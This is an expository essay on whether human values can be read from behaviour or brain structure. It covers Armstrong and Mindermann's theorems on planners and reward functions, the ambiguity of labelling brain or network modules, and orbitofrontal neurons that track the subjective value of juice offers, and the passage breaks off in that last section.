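# Reading human values from brain structure and neural value signals

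## Why look inside the brain for human values

Reading human values from the brain means working out what a person cares about from the structure and activity of her nervous system. Neuroeconomics, which combines economics, psychology and neuroscience to study how people choose, has taken up this idea. So have researchers in artificial intelligence, who need some account of human ends to build machines that serve them. Both fields usually infer values from behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit more sets of values than one might expect.

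A woman eats cake every evening and says that she wants to be healthy. She may value her health and be weak-willed, or she may value cake and talk about health because she enjoys the approval it brings. A friend who wanted to help would hide the cake in the first case and bring her better cake in the second. Asking her again would not settle which explanation is right, because her answer is more behavior that both can explain.

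### Planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) expresses this ambiguity mathematically by describing a person with two components. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a complete rule for what the person does in each situation. The person's rationality, biases and weakness of will all belong to the planner.

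An observer sees neither component, only the policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make things as easy as possible for the observer by supposing that he knows π perfectly. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce exactly that policy:

p(R) = π

Suppose the woman can choose only cake or fruit that evening. If she is weak-willed, her reward is 1 for fruit and 0 for cake, and her planner follows the reward function until evening, then picks whatever is sweetest. If she is insincere, her reward is 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, and her planner picks the option with the higher reward. Both combinations of reward function and planner lead her to eat cake, so both are compatible with her behavior.

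How many compatible pairs are there? Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
Then p(R) = π for the R in question, as required.

The planner in this proof is absurd, but the definition of a planner allows it. The woman's habits are therefore compatible with a love of health, a love of cake, or a love of stamps that never affects what she does. The second half of the theorem is just as easy to prove. For any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore keep almost any theory of her biases if he adjusts his theory of what she wants.

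### Three degenerate pairs

Some compatible pairs need no psychology, because an observer can build them mechanically from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three.

The indifferent pair combines the planner from the proof with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. On this account, the woman wants nothing, and she eats cake without pursuing any goal.

In the greedy pair, the planner g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function R₁ gives 1 to whatever the woman does in a situation and 0 to everything else. In the evening, cake scores 1 and fruit 0, so g selects cake. In every other situation g also selects what she does, so g(R₁) = π. Under this pair she appears perfectly rational, and even her mistakes, such as losing her keys, count as things she wanted.

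The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward function, so it describes her as always doing what she detests. The planner −g takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function −R₁ gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternatives. Cake scores −1 and fruit scores 0, so −g selects cake. In general, the negative of a planner satisfies −p(R) = p(−R), so −g(−R₁) = g(R₁) = π.

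Reversing both signs also leaves behavior unchanged for sensible pairs. The weak-willed woman who values health behaves exactly like a woman who values illness but whose planner treats every want as its opposite.

Mistaking one such pair for another can lead to much worse results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the loss as regret, the gap between the best result a reward function allows and the result a policy achieves. Drawing on earlier work about corrupted reward signals, they conclude that whatever policy a helper adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible in that environment. By the first theorem, that reward function is compatible with everything the person does.

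### Why more observation does not help

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. For instance, behaviour can't show whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because the best action stays the same. Watching a person in a single setting may also reveal too little about her rewards. If she acts optimally, an observer can solve this by watching her in many different settings, but not when the observer doesn't know how rational she is.

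Suppose the observer follows the woman for a year. She pays extra for cake in restaurants, and one morning she throws half a cake in the bin. This rules out the explanation that she simply likes cake and plans sensibly, because she would then have kept the cake. But the observer now has a longer policy to explain, and the theorem still applies. She may be weak-willed in the evenings and clear-headed in the mornings, or she may like cake at night and an empty fridge at breakfast.

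Probability theory makes the same point. For two compatible pairs A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so the first ratio on the right equals 1, and even a lifetime of observation leaves the observer's odds unchanged. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a joke theory of gravity, in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish the two theories, and a physicist can use either to make predictions. The choice between sets of preferences matters much more, because a machine built to satisfy one set would act quite differently from a machine built to satisfy another. A reader's comment under the essay gives two examples. One might infer that a habitual coffee drinker does not really want coffee and drinks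 it because of some limitation. By the same kind of reasoning, one might infer that people really want heroin, since those who try it go on to seek it, and that abstaining is the mistake.

Armstrong also published an informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. One reader objected that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. A few such observations, plus the assumption that people achieve their own goals better than chance would, rule out the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. His concern was that very many others survive, and that reaching a reasonable one requires a large amount of further information.

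The reader is right that the theorem shows only that we need some assumptions, not that good ones are scarce. But the assumption he proposes does not solve the original puzzle, because the cake-lover serves her ends well and the weak-willed woman presumably serves hers better than chance over her whole life. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the evening cake is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise that settles this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a value or an error that observation alone cannot supply. They liken the problem to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". People do read one another's wishes every day, often in agreement, and on Armstrong and Mindermann's account they can do so because they already share such assumptions. A preference for simple explanations cannot replace these assumptions, as the rest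 of their paper argues.

### The hope placed in the brain

The weak-willed woman and the insincere one behave alike, but we would expect their brains to differ. The first should have a concern for health that loses out each evening, and the second should have none. If a neuroscientist could find the part of the brain that holds a person's wants, and tell it apart from the parts that act on them, the choice among compatible pairs would no longer rest on behaviour.

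Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside does help. Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want to flatter him by losing. If she wants his money, her program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, her program might estimate the chance from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below one half. Both programs call here, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart, provided that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. Brains have no such labels.

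In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, structure and neural data. Engineers could then build the desirable ones into machines and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. The essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) addresses the more basic questions of what values are computationally and how the brain forms them.

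*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also describes a cautionary result from research on language. Investigators compared brain responses to podcasts with two artificial networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. The two networks predicted the brain responses equally well, even though the listeners spoke only English, so a good match with neural data did not identify the brain's goal. Language is very different from values, but inferring values from behaviour poses a similar problem, because different values can fit the same behaviour.

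### Brain areas and methods

Most of the evidence concerns a handful of structures.

- The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets. Many of its neurons track how much a good is worth to the animal choosing it.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and overlaps the inner part of the OFC. In human imaging studies its activity rises and falls with the worth of what is on offer.
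- The striatum lies deep in each hemisphere. It receives signals from most of the cortex, and it takes part in selecting actions and in learning from reward.
- Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and project to the striatum and the frontal lobes. Many of them signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before.
- The lateral prefrontal cortex covers the outer side of the frontal lobes. It helps to keep goals and rules in mind, and researchers often connect it with self-control.

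One hypothesis is that the formalism maps directly onto these parts of the brain, with the reward function in the dopamine system and the striatum, and the planner in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The cake-eater's conflict would then be between those parts. This mapping needs its own evidence.

Four methods supply most of the evidence. Single-neuron recording uses a fine electrode to pick up the impulses of individual cells, mostly in animals, and can show which quantity a cell's firing follows from moment to moment. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the whole living human brain. It can show where activity varies with a quantity, but only as an average over many neurons and several seconds. Stimulation alters activity with electric current, magnetic pulses or, in animals, light, and can show that changing activity in one region changes choices.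 Lesion studies compare people or animals with and without damage to a region, and can show whether an ability depends on it.

With each method, the experimenter relates brain structure or activity to something defined beforehand, such as a choice, a rating or a quantity of juice. What we can learn about values therefore depends on what the experimenter meant by "value".

### Three uses of the word "value"

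In ordinary speech, a person's values are what she cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the term notoriously imprecise and notes that much work on AI replaces values with preferences, calling them "reward" or "utility". In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses the case of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination, to distinguish values from preferences.

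Miriam wants the flu vaccination because she cares about not having the flu. Both attitudes are psychological facts about her.

An economist's utility function represents a person's preference ranking with numbers. If Miriam prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, being vaccinated gets the higher number. The function cannot show that she wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu.

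Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback, distinguishes reward from value, where economists use a single quantity. Reward is the immediate score of a state or an action. Value is the total reward that the learner expects to follow from it. Being vaccinated may bring Miriam no reward and still have value. De Font-Reaulx computes the value of such a means as the expected worth of the outcome with it minus the expected worth of the outcome without it. Say the flu counts as −10 and no flu as 0, and the vaccine cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 5. The expected worth is then −0.5 with the vaccine and −2 without, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5. For someone already immune, it is worth nothing. An observer who saw Miriam get vaccinated and concluded that she finds vaccination rewarding would be mistaking value for reward.

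Brain studies mostly measure subjective value, a relative of the economist's quantity. It is a number for how much an option is worth to the chooser, and researchers usually estimate it from choices. The term covers several things, as Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. It can mean the worth of a possible outcome, the worth of a gamble given its probabilities, or the difference in worth between two options. When an experiment offers a choice between a gamble and a sure payoff of zero, the worth of the gamble equals the difference in worth between the options, so a brain signal that follows one will also follow the other.

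*AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) considers the proposal that a person's values are given by their reward function, an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food and some social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. Books, sports and particular friends are not included, because people have to learn to value them. The argument for the proposal is that everything people learn to value develops from this function, which makes it in a sense the most fundamental thing a person values. The argument against it is that the brain generates its own reward signals, so directly stimulating the right tissue might produce a life of very high reward that few people would call good. Butlin adds that people may have several reward functions, if their different learning systems use different ones, or none, if the theory fits human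 beings badly.

The cake-eater shows why this matters. Cake is food and rewards her immediately, but her wish to be healthy in twenty years has to come from learning or foresight. Even before measuring anything, an observer who equated her values with her innate reward function would be biased towards concluding that she values the cake more.

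## Why a complete description of the brain leaves its parts unlabelled

Suppose neuroscientists knew how every neuron in the cake-eater's brain was wired and how each one responded to its inputs. They could simulate her brain on a computer, predict what she would do in any situation, and trace every step that led her to do it. Armstrong argued in 2020 that even this would not reveal what she values without an added assumption about which parts of her brain hold her values.

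### Three levels of access

Armstrong sorts knowledge of an agent, meaning anything that takes in observations and acts on them, into three levels.

- Black-box knowledge covers input and output. It amounts to knowing the agent's policy.
- White-box knowledge adds the algorithm: the modules inside the agent, the connections between them, and what each one computes.
- Structured white-box knowledge adds what the modules mean, for example that one holds beliefs and another holds preferences. Such a claim about a module is a label, or in Armstrong's word a tag.

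An engineer could have three levels of access to a robot that runs on a computer program. With black-box access, she can test the robot but cannot look inside its program. With white-box access, she can run the program line by line, but the names of all its variables and functions are random strings. With structured white-box access, the names are well chosen, so she can see that a certain number is the robot's estimate of its battery charge.

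Brain researchers have partial white-box access. In daily life, people have black-box access to one another, but they also have labels readily available because they have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. For example, when a speaker freezes on stage, the audience infers that he is afraid.

In principle, complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level. For example, an observer who could test an agent in every situation could write down its whole policy. The difficulty is inferring the next level from this knowledge.

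### Many algorithms for one behaviour

Two pupils can both answer 56 when asked for seven times eight, one by remembering the answer and the other by adding eight sevens. Their teacher cannot tell from the answer alone which method each pupil used. A programmer could always write a third procedure that gives the same answer but also computes a useless number and deletes it. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics are likewise very different formulations of quantum theory that turned out to be equivalent.

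Engineers meet this problem in system identification, where they model a system from its inputs and outputs. They usually choose the model that suits their purpose, such as controlling the system. Choosing simpler models also works well, because it removes idle routines. When the system is a brain, a researcher can in principle look inside and see which algorithm it runs. If the cake-eater's brain computes a forecast of her future health every evening and then overrides it, a complete description will include that computation.

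### Relabelling a three-part agent

Armstrong's example agent has three modules. Observations feed a beliefs module and a preferences module. Both feed an action selector, which produces the action.

Without their names, the modules are just X, Y and Z. In the cake-eater, X might change when she opens the refrigerator and sees cake, Y might rank sweet food above bland food, and Z might combine the two and send her to fetch a plate. The natural labels are beliefs for X and preferences for Y, but swapping them leaves the shape of the diagram unchanged, because X and Y each receive observations and feed Z. Under the swapped labels, her desires change whenever she opens the refrigerator, and she has a steady belief in sweetness. Z's arithmetic may not distinguish X from Y either, because a selector that multiplies an outcome's probability by its worth treats its two inputs alike.

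A more radical relabelling moves the boundaries between the parts. It applies "beliefs" only to the connection that carries X's input and "preferences" only to the connection that carries Y's input. Everything else, including the contents of X and Y, belongs to the action selector. The diagram still has three parts in the right order, but two of them only pass signals along.

This labelling reproduces the indifferent pair, whose planner ignores reward. The enlarged action selector contains the woman's whole rule for turning observations into actions, and her preferences contribute nothing to it. An onlooker can also move the boundary the other way and label nearly everything "preferences". This leaves almost nothing in the action selector and gives the greedy or the anti-greedy pair.

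If labels are just words attached to boxes, nothing prevents an onlooker from labelling a module "tuna". Armstrong accepts that the onlooker needs a good reason to call something a preference, and holds that finding such a reason is the whole problem.

### The simplicity result

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether this rule would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure the simplicity of an object x by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of x.

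Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function yields the policy. A program that outputs the pair therefore needs only a short addition, of a bits, to output the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

The policy in turn yields the indifferent pair with another short addition, of b bits:

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + b

Putting the two together, with c = a + b:

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

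This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one, so the complexity of the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum. Similar constructions give the same result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The sign-reversed pair (−p, −R) has nearly the same complexity as (p, R), because a program that outputs either pair can be made to output the other by adding little more than two minus signs.

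Suppose a sensible account of the cake-eater takes a million bits to describe and c is 50 bits. The account on which she wants nothing then takes at most 1,000,050 bits, and the sensible account with both signs reversed takes between 999,950 and 1,000,050 bits.

A difference of 50 bits may matter. The usual simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K, so a hypothesis that is 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times as probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior would strongly favour it over its reversal. However, K depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so a 50-bit advantage in one language may be a disadvantage in another. One could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as "00" and makes all its rivals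 enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations above are short, and treat complexities that differ by at most c as equal. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. An appendix to the paper sketches a proof that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum complexity when the measure counts running time as well as length. The greedy pairs do too, if the planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but admits mixtures, such as a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

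### The part that remains a conjecture

These proofs show that degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. They leave open whether the sensible pair is just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex.

They support it partly by pointing to how much detail a sensible account of human biases would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner must specify such an effect for every good and every person. Judgements of rationality also vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. People also disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible decomposition would therefore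 contain information about whoever made it, which the policy alone does not supply. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do, without agreeing on one.

A reviewer of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to the NeurIPS conference called the assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the score after finding their explanation convincing. Another critic granted that a sensible pair is complex, but replied that human behaviour is complex too. The sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy, in which case the program for the indifferent pair would have to contain the sensible pair. He added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Instead of explaining events by initial conditions and laws, a physicist could posit an empty void and a single law stating that all the events of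 history then occur, yet few people conclude that simplicity cannot help to find the laws of nature.

Armstrong answers that a sensible pair determines both the policy and a detailed map of the person's biases, meaning where she falls short of her own ends. In the degenerate pairs this map is trivial, because the shortfall is zero everywhere or the same constant everywhere. A program for the sensible pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that yields both the policy and the detailed map. It can be as short as the programs for the degenerate pairs only if some simple procedure computes the map from the policy, and nobody has found one. The critic objected that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. The failure to find a procedure is some evidence that none exists, but the conjecture is still open. Armstrong also makes a narrower claim that doesn't depend on the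 conjecture, that the sensible pair and its reversal differ in complexity by a few bits at most.

All these theorems concern policies. A neuroscientist with white-box access already has the algorithm and must compare different labellings of it. Armstrong offers no theorem for this case, but a similar count of bits applies. If an algorithm has 300 components and each gets one of three labels with no pattern, specifying the labels takes 300 × log₂ 3, or about 475 bits. Labelling nearly everything an action selector takes only one short sentence. A preference for simpler labellings will therefore tend to favour those that don't distinguish between parts of the agent.

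### What might fix the labels

This shows that structure and simplicity together do not determine the labels, but not that all labellings are equally good. Anyone who understands the word "desire" will reject the account on which the woman's desires change when she opens the refrigerator. The central question in several replies is whether observation can justify that rejection or whether it rests on an outside assumption.

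Readers of Armstrong's argument objected that a short description of the brain would divide it into modules anyway, because a program built from reusable parts is shorter than one full of repeated code. One reader gave the example of a hockey match, in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. A description that keeps what each team wants separate from how it plays needs to change only one item. In the example with 300 components, suppose the wiring already divides them into three blocks, and the diagram allows only two ways to label the blocks. Specifying the sensible labels then takes one bit instead of 475, so the labelling that assigns everything to the action selector no longer has much advantage in length. But the remaining bit is the choice between calling X the beliefs and Y the preferences or the reverse. Armstrong adds that the division that gives the shortest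 description need not be the one that separates preferences from everything else. He regards whether it does as an empirical question.

Functional role offers a more direct way to tell beliefs and preferences apart. According to functionalism, a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes. An experimenter can investigate a state's role by intervening. If stimulating X makes the woman walk to the refrigerator as though it held cake, and stimulating Y makes her start to prefer plain toast, then X behaves like a belief and Y like a preference. Such results constrain the labels far more than a diagram does, but only for someone who has already decided what role a preference plays. A person who labelled everything an action selector would describe both results as changes in how the woman selects actions, and would predict them just as well.

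Armstrong proposes a test that needs less theory. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so one could measure how much each module changes in response to observations and call the slower one preferences. This would correct the swapped labels in the cake-eater, but it is unreliable as a general rule, because her belief that Paris is in France has lasted longer than any wish for lunch, and her knowledge of grammar hardly changes at all. The rule describes a rough tendency, and the experimenter still has to assume it. Armstrong thinks that enough such assumptions might leave only labellings on which "preferences" are clearly preferences. A few are enough in what he calls the optimistic scenario, while in the pessimistic one beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a great many examples cannot separate them.

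One commenter questioned whether there is any module to label. The brain may have parameters a, b, c and d, and a person's preferences may be some function f(a, b, c, d) that no part of the brain computes. Similarly, anyone can work out a person's body mass index from her height and weight, though no organ contains it. Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but added that they might turn out to be a natural concept once people had defined them with some care.

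### Preferences as a stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this idea. We can predict an object's behaviour using physics, as astronomers do with planets. We can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The stance works well for predicting a chess program's next move but would be useless for predicting the orbit of Mars. On this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour that become visible to someone who takes the stance.

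In the essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong adapts Dennett's stance, which aims at prediction, to learn people's preferences in order to satisfy them. Predictive accuracy isn't enough for this purpose, because the degenerate pairs predict just as well as the sensible accounts. Humans avoid this problem because evolution gave them what he calls an empathy machine, which models other people as resembling oneself and makes the sensible accounts feel simple and obvious. He argues that those accounts would look complicated and arbitrary to an observer without it.

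Armstrong wrote the essay in reply to a reader, Veedrac, who objected that the theorems concern mathematical functions, whereas people are physical things. Veedrac argued that a physical person who competently seeks a good life may be much simpler than one who incompetently seeks a terrible one, even if the two functions are equally short. Veedrac also compared preferences to temperature. A scale that gives hotter objects higher numbers is no simpler than one that gives them lower numbers, but some objects are still hotter than others. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not ascribe any specific preferences to us, and that it is enough for us to have them by our own judgment.

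The comparison with temperature is strong because it separates a fact about a person from the scale used to express it. But it needs a counterpart to the thermometer, some state that counts as wanting more or wanting less regardless of who observes it. Veedrac proposes feeling, arguing that a life of agony really is worse for the person who lives it and that a superintelligent observer who understood experience would know this. That may be right, but it adds a claim about the worth of experiences, and Armstrong thinks observation cannot supply that kind of assumption.

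### Rocks that compute

An older dispute is about whether the program a physical system runs also depends on the observer, as labels may. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. He was objecting to the view that having a mind means running the right program, since by his argument a rock would run that program too.

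A traffic light is a simple automaton that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock warming in the sun for four seconds passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If "green" means r₁ or r₄, "amber" means r₂, and "red" means r₃, the rock goes through green, amber, red and green, as the traffic light's rules require. The same kind of labelling could be used for any other automaton without inputs.

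Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that the construction fails. The state "r₁ or r₄" is an arbitrary collection. More importantly, an automaton's rules specify what would happen in any state, including states the system never enters. For example, a traffic light would turn green if it were red. Nothing about the rock supports such a claim, since the construction records only what happened once. "If red, then green" is true of the rock only in the weak logical sense in which any "if" statement with a false first half is true. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the more modest claim that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program, the sequence of states the program passes through on one run. Even then, we may learn little about the system. The essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and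 Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of whole numbers "implements" any program in the same way, with the number 5 standing for step 5, so the mapping only lists the steps.

Chalmers's requirement strongly limits which algorithms a brain can run, and it answers the worry that white-box knowledge is arbitrary. It does not answer Armstrong's objection, because every conditional about the woman's brain stays true when an onlooker swaps the labels on X and Y. For example, whatever Z would do if X were in a different state, it would do the same under either labelling.

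### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Nobody can check a proposed label for a part of the brain against the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip for which such a check is possible. The chip and its near twin ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari game console. Engineers had photographed the 6502 and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and a simulation built on this map runs the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

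They first analysed the wiring, using the kind of algorithm researchers use to find types of neuron. It sorted the transistors into several types, some of which corresponded to real functions such as storing a bit. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not explain how the chip computes.

Next they removed transistors one at a time, as a lesion study removes tissue, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, which might lead an experimenter to conclude that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, since the transistors perform simple functions, such as adding, that one game needs and another does not.

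The example applies to the search for a part of the brain that holds values, because a region whose loss abolishes concern for the future may hold that concern or may perform some general operation that far-sighted choice depends on. The study is limited evidence for Armstrong's argument, though. It tests current methods on three complicated behaviours, and its authors think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Computer science students understand the 6502 fully. They know what registers (small stores for numbers) and adders are for, and can recognise them in the wiring. Those labels came from a theory of computing machines and from the engineers' design, whereas the theory of the brain is incomplete and there is no designer to consult.

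### Small networks with many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough interventions could identify the algorithm and its parts without such a theory. They used artificial neural networks small enough for a computer to enumerate candidate explanations. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network uses, such as AND and OR, and which neurons carry them out.

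The first method was to search the network for circuits, parts that compute XOR perfectly on their own. The search found 85. The next step was to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, so that the gates matched the neurons' activity at every step. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that did this.

The second method began with an algorithm and searched for neurons that act as its variables. To test a match, the experimenters changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked that the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different ways. Under the first method, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and choosing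 the simplest or sparsest explanation did not single one out.

Two features of the experiment probably inflate these numbers. Circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate, and a network trained on one easy task has spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. A brain performs many more tasks than these networks. The researchers concede that their networks differ drastically from large ones, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale must show why.

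There is a theoretical reason to expect this problem to persist. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly with any deep neural network if the mapping between them may take any form. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights, and the mappings also worked on data not used to find them. The result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, but these matches also hold under interventions, the kind of test that Chalmers's conditionals call for. Restricting the mapping to simple linear functions avoids the result, but a researcher who does so is assuming that the network stores information in linear form and has to justify this on other grounds.

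Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same ambiguity in language models trained on ordinary text. In one test the models answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activity to what it had been during the simpler question about the main character. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence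 threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation, but it suggests that ambiguity about parts varies from case to case.

In another test, Yavuz used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, this shows that the selected neurons held something the answer depended on. Yavuz then gave them the activity they had shown during other questions, and the answer hardly changed, because their activity was nearly the same whatever the question. He therefore found no sign that they carried any information about the city, although the model needed them to answer well. An experimenter who wants to show that a cell represents the worth of an apple must likewise vary that worth and see whether the cell's activity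 follows.

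## Neurons that track subjective value

No instrument measures subjective value, so experimenters infer it from choices. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) gives the example of someone in an ice cream shop who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate and two of vanilla. To her, one scoop of chocolate has the same subjective value as two of vanilla. If value rises in proportion to amount, an experimenter can express the value of any quantity of either flavour in scoops of vanilla, and look for neurons whose firing follows that number.

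### An exchange rate between juices

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) had monkeys choose between offers of juice. On each trial, a monkey looked at the centre of a screen while coloured squares showed two offers. The colour showed the kind of juice and the number of squares showed the amount. The monkey chose by moving its eyes to one of two targets, and then received the juice. The amounts changed from trial to trial, so the experimenters could see how much of one juice it took for the monkey to choose it over the other.

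In one session the monkey chose between water and Kool-Aid, a fruit-flavoured drink. It preferred water when the amounts were equal, and was roughly indifferent between one drop of water and four of Kool-Aid. A curve fitted to all its choices put the indifference point at 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid to one of water.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, give a version of the curve that they used in later experiments. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, it is

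P(choose B) = Φ(η × [ln(q_B / q_A) − ln ρ])

where q_A and q_B are the amounts of the two juices, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The relative value ρ is the ratio of amounts at which the monkey is indifferent. The steepness η shows how consistently it chooses. Suppose ρ is 2 and η is 4. With three drops of B against one of A, the monkey takes B about 95 per cent of the time, and with one drop of each it almost never does. If η falls to 2, those figures become 79 and 8 per cent. The monkey still values the juices at two to one, but its choices are noisier.

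Using the exchange rate from the water session, the experimenter can convert every offer into drops of Kool-Aid. The numbers below show how many drops each of three offers would equal.

| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the water | Value of the Kool-Aid | Value of the chosen drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 water or 2 Kool-Aid | Water | 4.1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 4.1 | 6 | 6 |
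| 2 water or 6 Kool-Aid | Water | 8.2 | 6 | 8.2 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 cells in the OFC and used linear regression to test how closely a straight line could relate their firing rates to quantities like these. They found three kinds of cells.

- Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices. A cell of this kind for water would fire at the same rate in the top two rows of the table and at a different rate in the bottom row, whatever the monkey chose.
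- Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes, so their rate would differ in all three rows.
- Chosen juice cells, which the experimenters at first called taste cells, respond to the identity of the chosen drink. Their rate would be the same in the top and bottom rows, where the monkey takes water, and different in the middle one.

In a session with another pair of juices, one drop of A was worth 1.9 drops of B, so one drop of A and two drops of B had nearly the same subjective value, as did two of A and four of B, or three of A and six of B. One chosen value cell fired faster as the value of the chosen juice rose from about 2 to 4 to 6 drops of B, and a straight line accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in its response. If the cell had tracked the number of drops, it would have fired differently for one drop of A than for two of B, and if it had tracked only flavour,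 its firing would not have changed with the amount.

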